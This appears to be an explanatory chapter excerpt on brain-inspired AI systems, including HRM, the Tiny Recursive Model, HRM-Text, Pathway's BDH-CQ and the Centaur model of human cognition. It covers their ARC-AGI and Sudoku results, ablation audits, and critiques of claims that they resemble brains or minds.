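Soar and ACT-R get their structure from theories of the mind. Other systems copy some aspect of how the brain's regions connect or how its neurons behave. The best-known recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Sapient Intelligence, the start-up whose founders expect to reach AGI first, released it in June 2025.

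In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that HRM scored 40.3% (usually quoted as 41%) on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the original set of coloured-grid puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger LLM, scored 34.5%. HRM has only 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned from about 1,000 tasks without any earlier training on text. Guan Wang of Sapient, the first author (not Pei Wang, who created NARS), and his colleagues attributed HRM's success to a hierarchy modelled on the brain. They saw HRM as potentially "a transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

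Sapient also published the code, so outsiders could take the system apart and find out which pieces mattered.

### How HRM solves a puzzle

In the brain, higher regions of the cortex tend to change their activity slowly and keep track of the overall situation, while lower regions deal quickly with details. HRM imitates this with a slow module called H and a fast module called L. Each module has a state, a large block of numbers that works like a page of notes. The modules update their notes like this:

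z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, z_L and z_H are the two states, f_L and f_H are the modules, and the arrow means "replace with". L updates its state twice, each time using its old state, H's state and the puzzle. H then updates its state using L's. This cycle runs twice, so the order is L, L, H, L, L, H. A final layer turns H's state into a predicted grid.

A network that keeps updating a single state tends to settle, after which further steps change almost nothing. HRM uses two speeds to avoid this. Each update of H gives L a new starting point, which restarts L's computation.

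Inside, both modules consist of ordinary transformer blocks, so HRM's layout comes from the brain but its building blocks don't.

Several other parts of the system surround the two modules:

1. Augmentation. Before training, a program makes up to 1,000 extra versions of each task by rotating and flipping the grids, shifting them and swapping colours.
2. Puzzle identifiers. Each version of a task gets its own label. The network sees one input grid and its label, but never the task's other examples.
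3. Refinement. After the six updates, the network predicts an answer, the training program corrects it, and the network tries again from the notes it already has. This outer loop runs for up to 16 rounds.
4. Halting. An extra output estimates whether to stop or do another round. It learns this from whether the answers turn out to be right. It saves time in training, while in testing the network does all 16 rounds.
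5. Voting. At test time, the network solves 1,000 versions of the test grid. The program reverses each rotation or colour swap and submits the two most common answers.

HRM learns each task's rule in an unusual way, using a label called a puzzle identifier. Suppose the rule is to fill every closed shape with yellow. A person would work this out by looking at the three examples together. HRM instead gets one example at a time, always with the same label, and has to produce the right output. Over many repetitions, the numbers stored for that label come to represent something like "fill closed shapes with yellow". HRM then receives the test grid with the same label. Its training data must therefore include the example pairs from the tasks it will be tested on, though not the test answers.

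The "about 1,000 tasks" in HRM's training set were 960 tasks: 400 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, 160 from a similar benchmark called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 3,988 original pairs of grids, which augmentation turned into more than 3.6 million. They also found that the figure of 27 million parameters leaves out the table of labels, which holds another 449 million. HRM is therefore larger than the 27 million figure suggests, though it looks up only one label at a time and so does much less computing than an ordinary network of its full size.

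### The comparison with a mouse's brain

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that the trained network had come to resemble a brain. They used the participation ratio, which roughly counts how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_n²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in two directions, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. If the amounts are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

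In the mouse cortex, higher regions have a larger participation ratio than lower ones. HRM showed the same pattern after training on Sudoku puzzles. H's ratio was about 90 and L's was about 30, a factor of about 3, compared with about 2.25 in the mouse. Before training, both modules had a ratio of just over 40, so the difference came from learning.

This is evidence of structural resemblance, and most brain-inspired systems have no such evidence. But it doesn't show that the resemblance helps HRM solve puzzles. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational. They note that a causal test would require interfering with the H module and measuring the effect, and that the result would be hard to interpret.

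### ARC Prize's audit

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes an audit from August 2025. The auditors first ran HRM on tasks that are not publicly available. HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per task, and 2% (two or three tasks) on 120 tasks from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize considered HRM's 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks impressive for such a small model. The drop from 41% on the public tasks was at the high end of what ARC Prize normally sees, and may be partly because the two sets aren't equally difficult. If HRM had simply overfitted to the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected it to score about 10% or less on the hidden ones. ARC Prize didn't consider HRM's 2% on ARC-AGI-2 meaningful progress.

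They then used ablations to find out why HRM worked, changing one part of the system at a time. Wang and colleagues had already compared HRM, which scored 40.3%, with a transformer of the same size, which scored 21%. But by Wang and colleagues' own description, they had both replaced the transformer with the hierarchy and added the halting mechanism that goes with repeated refinement, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

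ARC Prize varied them separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, restates the main results as follows:

| | One round | Repeated refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | About the same as HRM | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

Refinement adds 20 points to HRM's score (bottom row), while the hierarchy adds 3.3 points (right-hand column). In every setting ARC Prize tried, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. HRM also does more computing than a transformer with the same number of parameters, so the hierarchy may not account for all of the remaining gap.

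A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points. Refinement seems to help mainly by making the network learn better during training, and less by giving it more processing time on a particular puzzle. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but given only one in the test beat a network trained with one round by more than 15 points.

The halting mechanism changed scores by only a few points compared with always running 16 rounds. Augmentation helped a lot, but 300 versions of each task worked almost as well as 1,000. Changing how often H and L updated, in either direction, made the results worse.

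The auditors also trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the other 560 tasks. It still scored 31% on the public test. Most of its performance therefore came from training on examples from the same puzzles it was tested on, and training on other puzzles added about 10 points. ARC Prize compared this to CompressARC, a system that trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle. According to Chollet and colleagues, CompressARC scores 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with only 76,000 parameters and doesn't use a brain-inspired hierarchy.

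Training on the examples is fair, since the benchmark tests learning from a few examples. But a person can learn from them within seconds of seeing a new puzzle. HRM needs a puzzle label that it has already trained with, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until someone adds the examples to its training data and trains it further. This is a serious limitation in a system meant to lead to general intelligence.

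The audit supports Sapient's result that HRM scores well for its size, including on hidden tasks, but not its explanation that the brain-like hierarchy is responsible. HRM kept nearly all of its performance without the two-module hierarchy. Most of the gain came from a training loop that would also work with an ordinary transformer.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, then removed the brain-inspired elements from HRM's design. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small two-layer network in place of HRM's two four-layer networks. With 7 million parameters, again not counting the labels, it scored 44.6% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM won the $50,000 first prize for papers in the ARC Prize 2025 competition.

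TRM still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without reference to the brain. One is the current answer and the other is working notes, like a half-filled Sudoku grid and the possible digits written in the margin. The network improves the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and then repeats both steps.

She tested each choice on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing:

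| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for tracing errors | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

The results in the table count against most of the biological reasoning behind HRM. Adding a second network made TRM worse. To find which earlier steps caused an error, HRM's training program uses the shortcut in the fifth row, tracing the error back through only the last update of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues recommended it partly because a brain could plausibly do it. In TRM, the shortcut lowered the score by 31 points. However, two states worked much better than one, so part of HRM's design was useful even if the reasons for it were wrong.

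HRM reached near-perfect accuracy on complex Sudokus in experiments that used a full training set of about 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 training examples, its accuracy was 55%. The paper's abstract mentions the near-perfect results and the 1,000 examples together, which can give the impression that 1,000 examples were enough to reach that accuracy.

TRM shares HRM's main weakness. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a version of TRM that ARC Prize had used for verification. It scored 40% with the usual vote over 1,000 versions of each puzzle, but 29.25% when it gave a single answer. It scored zero when they kept the grids the same but replaced the puzzle labels with blank or random ones, so the network couldn't work out the rule from the grids alone.

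They also stopped the network partway through its recursive steps. It scored 38.25% on ARC-AGI-1 after the first step and 40.5% after the last, so a system known for reasoning in repeated steps seems to reach most of its correct answers in the first one. They tested only one version, with fewer cycles than the best TRM, and other versions may rely more on their later steps.

### What remains of the hierarchy

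Studies from September to November 2026 gave more mixed results. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones, keeping the number of parameters equal. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The two designs performed almost equally on arithmetic. The researchers concluded that the benefit of repeated reasoning doesn't depend on an explicit hierarchy.

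Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer that repeatedly refines a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. They also found that HRM's two modules, H and L, had taken on separate jobs. On Sudoku, H held a solution that gradually improved. Replacing H's state with one from a different puzzle moved the output toward that puzzle and even changed some of the digits given at the start. On mazes, the path was mostly in L's state instead. The division of labour is therefore real, but it doesn't always match the idea of a slow planner directing a fast worker, and it didn't make HRM better at Sudoku than the single-state transformer.

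Neri and colleagues added a third level of nested updates to HRM, TRM and a related model. They trained the systems so little that even the unmodified versions solved almost nothing, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra level would help.

The most interesting evidence for Sapient's original idea comes from a paper that tried to simplify it further. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states and nested loops with one state and one loop. Their system, STRM, scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Different numbers within the single state change at different speeds, according to this rule:

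s ← (1 − a)s + a × o

s is one of the numbers in the state, o is the network's newest output for it, and a sets how fast it changes. If a is 1, the new output replaces the old value completely. If a is 1/49, the slowest rate they used on Sudoku, each step keeps 48/49 of the old value, and after 30 steps about 54% of the original is still there. The fast numbers work as scratch paper, and STRM reads its answer only from the slow ones.

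On Sudoku-Extreme, STRM solved 91.2% of puzzles. It solved 81.9% when every number changed at the same moderate speed, and 55.0% with no averaging at all. Mixing fast and slow processes therefore added about 9 points, even without separate modules. Glass and colleagues think the slow part helps because it stops the network from memorising its training puzzles. HRM's creators found this useful mix of speeds by thinking about the brain, although engineers had built networks with several speeds more than a decade earlier.

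The gain is also specific to small puzzle-solvers with little data. Glass and colleagues mention that the Universal Reasoning Model, a plain transformer run in a loop, gets 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1, though it is larger than STRM and trains for longer. Ordinary mistakes can affect scores just as much. TRM's original code flipped and rotated its training mazes in a way that sometimes paired them with the wrong answers. After fixing this and adjusting the training, Glass and colleagues got 94.5% from TRM on a maze test, compared with its published score of 85.3%.

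### HRM-Text

Solving puzzles alone wouldn't bring Sapient close to AGI, and in May 2026 it tried the same idea on language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1 billion parameters. They trained it on 40 billion unique tokens (words or pieces of words), repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 processors and, by their estimate, cost $1,472.

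HRM-Text did relatively well at maths and less well on tests that depend on knowing many facts. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 56.2% on the harder MATH test, compared with 75.5% and 40.0% for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, HRM-Text scored 60.7% and Olmo 3 scored 65.8%. Training Olmo 3 took about 250 times as much computing.

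These are Sapient's own measurements. Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had appeared in the training data and found a statistically significant effect on one reading test, DROP, under one of two settings. About 3,000 of DROP's roughly 9,500 questions overlapped almost completely with the training data. HRM-Text scored 81.1% on the questions with no overlap, compared with 82.3% overall, so the overlap doesn't explain much of the overall score.

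Much of the efficiency comes from how Sapient trained the model. Unlike an ordinary LLM, HRM-Text trains only on questions with answers, and only its errors on the answers count. It can also look at the whole question at once, instead of reading it strictly from left to right. Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time, with equal computing for each version:

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K |
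|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary training | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Only the answers count | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Looks at the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM in place of the transformer | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The first HRM paper lacked this kind of ablation. On GSM8K, the training changes added about 27 points and the HRM architecture added 9.5. On MMLU, the training changes added 12.6 points and the architecture added 7.6. Here, the architecture made a clear difference even with compute held constant.

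But the last row replaces a plain transformer with a looped, two-speed network, so the improvement could come from the loop rather than the two speeds. Sapient's other comparisons are mixed. On DROP, HRM-Text scored 82.2%, while two simpler looped designs of the same size scored 76.2% and 79.9%. A version with TRM's single shared module was unstable at 1 billion parameters and did much worse, but it also had fewer recursions than HRM. At 0.6 billion parameters, with equal recursions, the two designs scored about the same on GSM8K, though HRM needed half as much computing.

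A separate test in October 2026, reported in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, found less benefit. The experiment added a second state and a two-speed schedule to a looped language model while keeping its size, number of steps and training budget the same. Scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others, with a large drop on a set of 500 maths problems. Both states shared one module, whereas HRM-Text uses two, so the result counts against the two-speed schedule by itself but leaves open Sapient's claim for separate modules.

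The $1,472 also excludes the cost of producing the training data. Four of the seven groups of data used to train HRM-Text are tagged as having synthetic answers, which normally means that another AI model wrote them. One consists of Wikipedia articles rewritten as exercises. Another originally included long chains of reasoning, mostly from models trained by reinforcement learning, but Sapient removed these before training. Some of HRM-Text's efficiency may therefore come from larger models that had already turned raw text into clean questions and answers. A child who learns from little data doesn't have that advantage, so HRM-Text is weak evidence that a human-like layout leads to human-like learning. Wang and colleagues present it more modestly, as proof that training a competitive small model can be cheap.

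### Dragon Hatchling and BDH-CQ

Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, takes its ideas from individual neurons more than from the brain's overall layout. In 2025 it introduced Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a language-model design meant to replace the transformer. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) lists four features that BDH takes from biology: its units interact locally, few are active at once, the network keeps a lasting internal state, and that state keeps adjusting as new information arrives.

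Pathway calls the design of Dragon Hatchling (BDH) "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* went further, claiming that Pathway had designed it to accurately simulate how neurons connect and strengthen as the brain learns. It also suggested that wordless reasoning might be the next step toward human-like intelligence. Pathway's description is safer, since BDH runs on ordinary processors and uses a simplified form of the attention found in transformers.

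BDH-CQ, which Pathway announced in August 2026, applies the design to ARC-AGI-1. It avoids HRM's problem with labels. The network reads the example pairs one after another and stores what it learns from them in its memory. In the simplest version, the update is:

S_t = S_(t−1) + U(D_t)

S_t is the memory after example t, D_t is that example, and U turns the example into a change to the memory. After three examples, the memory contains something from each. The network then reads the test grid and works on it through repeated internal steps, without putting its reasoning into words. Its parameters stay fixed, and it doesn't need to have seen the puzzle in training. This is closer to what a person does with a new puzzle, and it makes BDH-CQ a more convincing test of learning from examples than HRM or TRM.

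With 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 29.5%. Each task took about 0.85 seconds of processor time, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.040 per task. A price cut in July 2026 lowered that to about $0.008, still about 11 times the cost of BDH-CQ. However, the BDH-CQ figure is Pathway's estimate of its own computing cost, while the Luna figure is the price OpenAI charges customers. Pathway also acknowledges that it built BDH-CQ for this kind of puzzle, while the commercial models are general-purpose.

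An audit reproduced BDH-CQ's 29.5% score, but the auditors had co-written the paper, and they used the public tasks. HRM scored 9 points lower on hidden tasks than on public ones. BDH-CQ also solved about 60% of the ConceptARC tasks, but this is weaker evidence because its training data included ConceptARC.

The more informative experiments used new puzzles that the researchers generated after training. In one, BDH-CQ had to sort bars from shortest to tallest after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly always right with up to five bars, but it got 29 of 36 answers right with six, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. In a follow-up, adding one eight-bar example raised the score on eight bars from 0 to 13 out of 24. A person who has understood "sort by height" can apply it to eight bars as easily as to four, so BDH-CQ had learned something narrower from the same examples.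 It did apply other rules, such as copying a pattern to several places, well beyond the examples.

Researchers outside Pathway can't yet test BDH-CQ the way ARC Prize tested HRM. The exact update rules, network dimensions and full training recipe are proprietary, so they can't replace the neuron-like parts with ordinary ones and run the system again. BDH-CQ's low cost might come from sparse activity and a lasting memory, or from the large collection of ARC-style training puzzles. What ARC Prize found with HRM is a reason not to assume that the sparse activity and memory are responsible.

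ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and in late 2026 it is a poor test of which system is most capable. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites an LLM-based system that scored 77.1% at about $2.56 per task. That is more than twice BDH-CQ's score, at over 3,000 times the cost.

The benchmark is still useful for experiments because a small team can train a network on it in a few days, change one part and measure the effect. This is how researchers learned that refinement mattered more to HRM than its hierarchy. They can also use it to compare the cost of specialised systems that do the same job. A claim to be closest to AGI needs harder tests, such as ARC-AGI-2. HRM scored 2% on that benchmark's hidden tasks, while *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports an official score of 72.9% for a system built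 on commercial LLMs, at $38.99 per task.

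## Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

Centaur is an LLM trained on choices from psychology experiments and designed to predict what a participant will do next. It draws on people's behaviour, whereas HRM and BDH borrow ideas from the brain. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in July 2025. Marcel Binz is a cognitive scientist at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre.

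### How the researchers made Centaur

The researchers first built Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Some participants chose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others chose between lotteries, used tarot cards to predict the weather, or watched a stream of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one two places back. The researchers converted the data into plain-text transcripts, each of which gives the experiment's instructions and then lists what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened.

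They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open LLM from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on these transcripts. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added roughly 100 million new ones, or 0.15% of the original total. They trained the new parameters only to predict people's responses, not to write instructions. Training took about five days on one processor.

Nothing in this procedure builds in a theory of the mind, and Centaur's grasp of language comes from Llama.

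### New participants and altered tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur gives a probability to each option a person could choose, and the score for each choice is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability Centaur gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. A model that gave that option a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each of two options a probability of 0.5 would score about 0.69.

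Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Specialised cognitive models, each designed by psychologists for a particular kind of task, such as choosing between risky bets, averaged 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to what people did, and the specialised models about 57%. According to The Debrief, a specialised model did better than Centaur on only one of 32 tasks, which involved judging grammar.

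Because Centaur and Llama differ only in the fine-tuning, comparing them works as an ablation. The human data clearly did improve the predictions.

Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data:

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar treasure hunt, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
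| Logic questions like those in a law school entrance test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The slot-machine result is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model was a weak baseline. It barely beat guessing among three options, which scores about 1.10. Psych-101 also contains games with two options and games with more than three. The logic questions differed more from the training data, because the researchers had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from it.

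The researchers also let Centaur play some games by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In one slot-machine game it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and it tried out uncertain machines about as often as they did. In another experiment, participants predicted the moves of players in simple economic games. People find human players easier to predict than artificial agents with matching statistics. Centaur did too, predicting human players with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%. The researchers counted the low score as a success because they wanted Centaur to have the same weaknesses as people.

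### Response times and brain scans

People usually take longer over a choice when they are less sure of it. Psychologists can measure the uncertainty as entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_n ln p_n)

Each p is the probability of one option. Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69, while a 90% and a 10% option give 0.33. Binz and colleagues used the entropies of Centaur's predictions to predict nearly four million human response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation with Centaur's entropies, 75% with Llama's and 77% with those of the specialised models. Centaur's 10-point lead over the specialised models is more informative than the 87%, since the other models come fairly close. An early version of the paper, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reported 58% for Centaur and about 40% for each of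 the others. The Nature version analysed the logarithms of the response times and entropies.

This doesn't mean that Centaur hesitates over hard choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that its running time depends on the hardware, and that its entropies come from the same probabilities it uses to predict choices. A model that predicts choices well should therefore do well on this test too.

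The brain data came from 94 people who played the treasure hunt in a scanner. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal numbers. These predictions were better than those made from Llama's internal numbers, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. In a second dataset, from five people reading short sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007.

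Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, doubt that this shows a brain-like process. A player's brain and any program that can predict the player's choices must both contain information about the game. Because a separate equation is fitted for every brain region, that shared information could produce the correlation even if the brain and the program work in completely different ways.

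### What the researchers claimed

Binz and colleagues wanted to help psychologists towards a unified theory of cognition, the goal that Newell had set for Soar. They did not claim that Centaur was an AGI or close to one. They called a model that can predict behaviour in any domain an important step towards such a theory, and left turning Centaur into a theory to future research. Orr and colleagues say that the early version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the researchers toned this claim down for Nature.

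Helmholtz Munich's press release announcing the model went further than the paper. Its title, *AI That Thinks Like Us*, suggests a shared way of thinking, although most of the evidence concerned whether the model and people make the same choices. In the release, Binz said the tool could predict human behaviour "in any situation described in natural language". The paper's claim covers any experiment that can be described in words, which is narrower but still very broad for a model tested on a small sample of possible experiments.

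The New York Times (2025) opened its story with the race to build AGI. When the newspaper asked Binz about the complaint that Centaur doesn't explain the mind, he agreed that it did not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for other people's theories.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

People's choices follow patterns over time. Someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row may well press it again, and a program can use this to predict choices without any information about the game. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested whether Centaur does this by separating the task from the history of choices. On some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even without a task description. On others, it did worse than those models once the history was removed.

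Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one of them, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw and did.
- They removed everything except the keys that the participant pressed.
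- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed or replaced the instructions, and on two when they gave it only the key presses. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions. They also found that it did best on every task with the original text, so it must have been using some of what they removed.

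The test that instructed Centaur to output J is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. The transcript still showed a real participant pressing other keys, so anyone trying to predict that participant would soon learn to ignore the instruction. Centaur was trained to predict people, not to follow instructions. The test with only key presses is better evidence of a shortcut, because its text contained nothing about the task.

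Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, right or wrong, but Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* described the experiment as though Centaur had kept choosing correct answers after an instruction to pick option A. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider research programme but enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's makers had not replied to Live Science's questions when the article came out.

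A larger study in August 2026 found less support for the shortcut theory. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller LLMs on Psych-101. For 27 experiments, they then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic wording, while keeping the choices and the general sentence pattern the same. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance.

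Oh and Gobet's models therefore relied heavily on the content of the tasks. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar wording, and Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur. But they used the same data and a similar training method, and they covered far more experiments than Liu and Ding. The two results are compatible, because a history of key presses can be enough to beat a specialised model on a few tasks even if a model needs the task details to do well on most of them.

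Oh and Gobet also found that, with new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their own copy of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many. With experiments from outside Psych-101, larger models did much better than smaller ones, and only 3 of the 14 models beat the best LLM that had no training on human choices. The largest of the 14 had 14 billion parameters, so Centaur may do better on unfamiliar experiments than they did. Still, training on human choices seems to help mainly with experiments that resemble the training data.

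### Recalling 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could produce. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from the journal Science, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people can commonly remember about seven. The story also reports that the team could prompt Centaur to respond in 1 millisecond in a test of reaction time.

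Both results follow from how an LLM works. The digits stay in the text that Centaur receives, so it can look back at any of them and does not need to hold them in mind as a person does. Its "reaction time" is a number that it predicts as part of the transcript, not a measurement of how long it took. Centaur predicted participants' answers well in the digit-memory experiments in Psych-101, but it evidently had not learned a general limit on memory.

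Bowers concluded that nobody should trust Centaur outside its training data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), by Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, adds that a good average score can hide failures of this kind. Psychologists learn most about the mind from particular effects, such as memory failing on longer lists, and Bowers and colleagues think the Nature paper didn't test enough of these.

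### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur passed all these tests, Bowers and colleagues would still object that successful prediction isn't explanation. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as a clock with hands but works in a completely different way.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues develop this objection in more detail. Several of them have worked on ACT-R or the Common Model of Cognition, so they have a stake in the rival approach. They argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. ACT-R's memory equation, for example, doesn't allow a fact to become easier to recall the longer a person goes without using it. If someone invented data in which this happened, an ACT-R model would fit them badly, but an LLM could probably learn the pattern easily. A failed prediction by Centaur also wouldn't refute any particular idea about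 the mind, because the fault could lie in the data, the training method or any of 70 billion parameters.

Binz and colleagues had said that Centaur satisfies most of Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues apply the same criteria and judge that Centaur meets three (using a lot of knowledge, coping with the unexpected and using language) and may meet one. They judge that it fails four, including learning from the environment, because its parameters don't change after training. They regard the remaining four as unspecified or unknown.

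Another objection is that Centaur reads a text description of each experiment, while many of the participants saw pictures or had to react to something on a screen. It would be easy to test whether people given the text version would make the same choices, but nobody has done so.

But Orr and colleagues go too far when they say there is no path from Centaur to a theory of cognition. The Nature paper gives an example of one. In an earlier experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers prompted another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

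The researchers turned this rule into a program and scored it with a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, in which people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted mix of the two considerations. The new rule scored 71.7, so it predicts about as well as Centaur and is in a form that a psychologist can read.

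In this case the researchers used Centaur to find where their explanation was incomplete, then worked out the missing part themselves. This is a useful role, but it was only one experiment, with fewer than 100 participants. Oh and Gobet see a similar use for their own models, which could estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all.

### How LAPITHS scores structural resemblance

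Da Pelo and colleagues propose LAPITHS, a framework for measuring how closely a system's internal processes match human ones. They call it a fallacy to assume that an AI system works like a person because its answers are like a person's. LAPITHS therefore gives separate scores for structure, generality and how well the system's performance matches people's.

They applied it to the treasure hunt, which psychologists call the two-step task. A player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, and the chosen alien may hand over treasure.

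Psychologists think that people combine two strategies. One is to repeat whatever led to treasure, which they model by adjusting the value of a choice after each result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

α is the learning rate. If an alien's value is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the player finds treasure worth 1, the value rises to 0.6. The other strategy uses knowledge of where the ships go:

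value of a ship = 0.7 × value of its usual planet + 0.3 × value of the other planet

If the blue planet is worth 0.4 and the red one 0.6, the ship that usually goes to blue is worth 0.46 and the other is worth 0.54. The two strategies lead to different choices when the ship that usually goes to blue lands on red and the player finds treasure there. Someone who repeats what worked takes the same ship again, while someone who considers the odds switches to the ship that usually goes to red.

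Da Pelo and colleagues turned this account into four criteria and gave Centaur 1 or 0 for each:

| What people are thought to do | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust values immediately after each reward | 1/3 | 0 |
| Combine the odds of reaching each planet with its value | 1/3 | 0 |
| Remember the first choice until the reward arrives | 1/6 | 1 |
| Work with a small, limited memory | 1/6 | 0 |

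This gives Centaur 0.17 for structure, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance. It scores 0.37 for generality because it can't see or move. The overall score, in which structure counts for half, is 0.42.

The 256 digits are good evidence that the zero for limited memory is right. The zero for combining odds with values has weaker support. Da Pelo and colleagues gave it because a transformer has no explicit table of the odds, but they didn't look inside Centaur for a hidden one. Researchers found the Othello model's hidden board only by looking inside it. Until someone does the same with Centaur, the low structural score partly reflects a lack of evidence.

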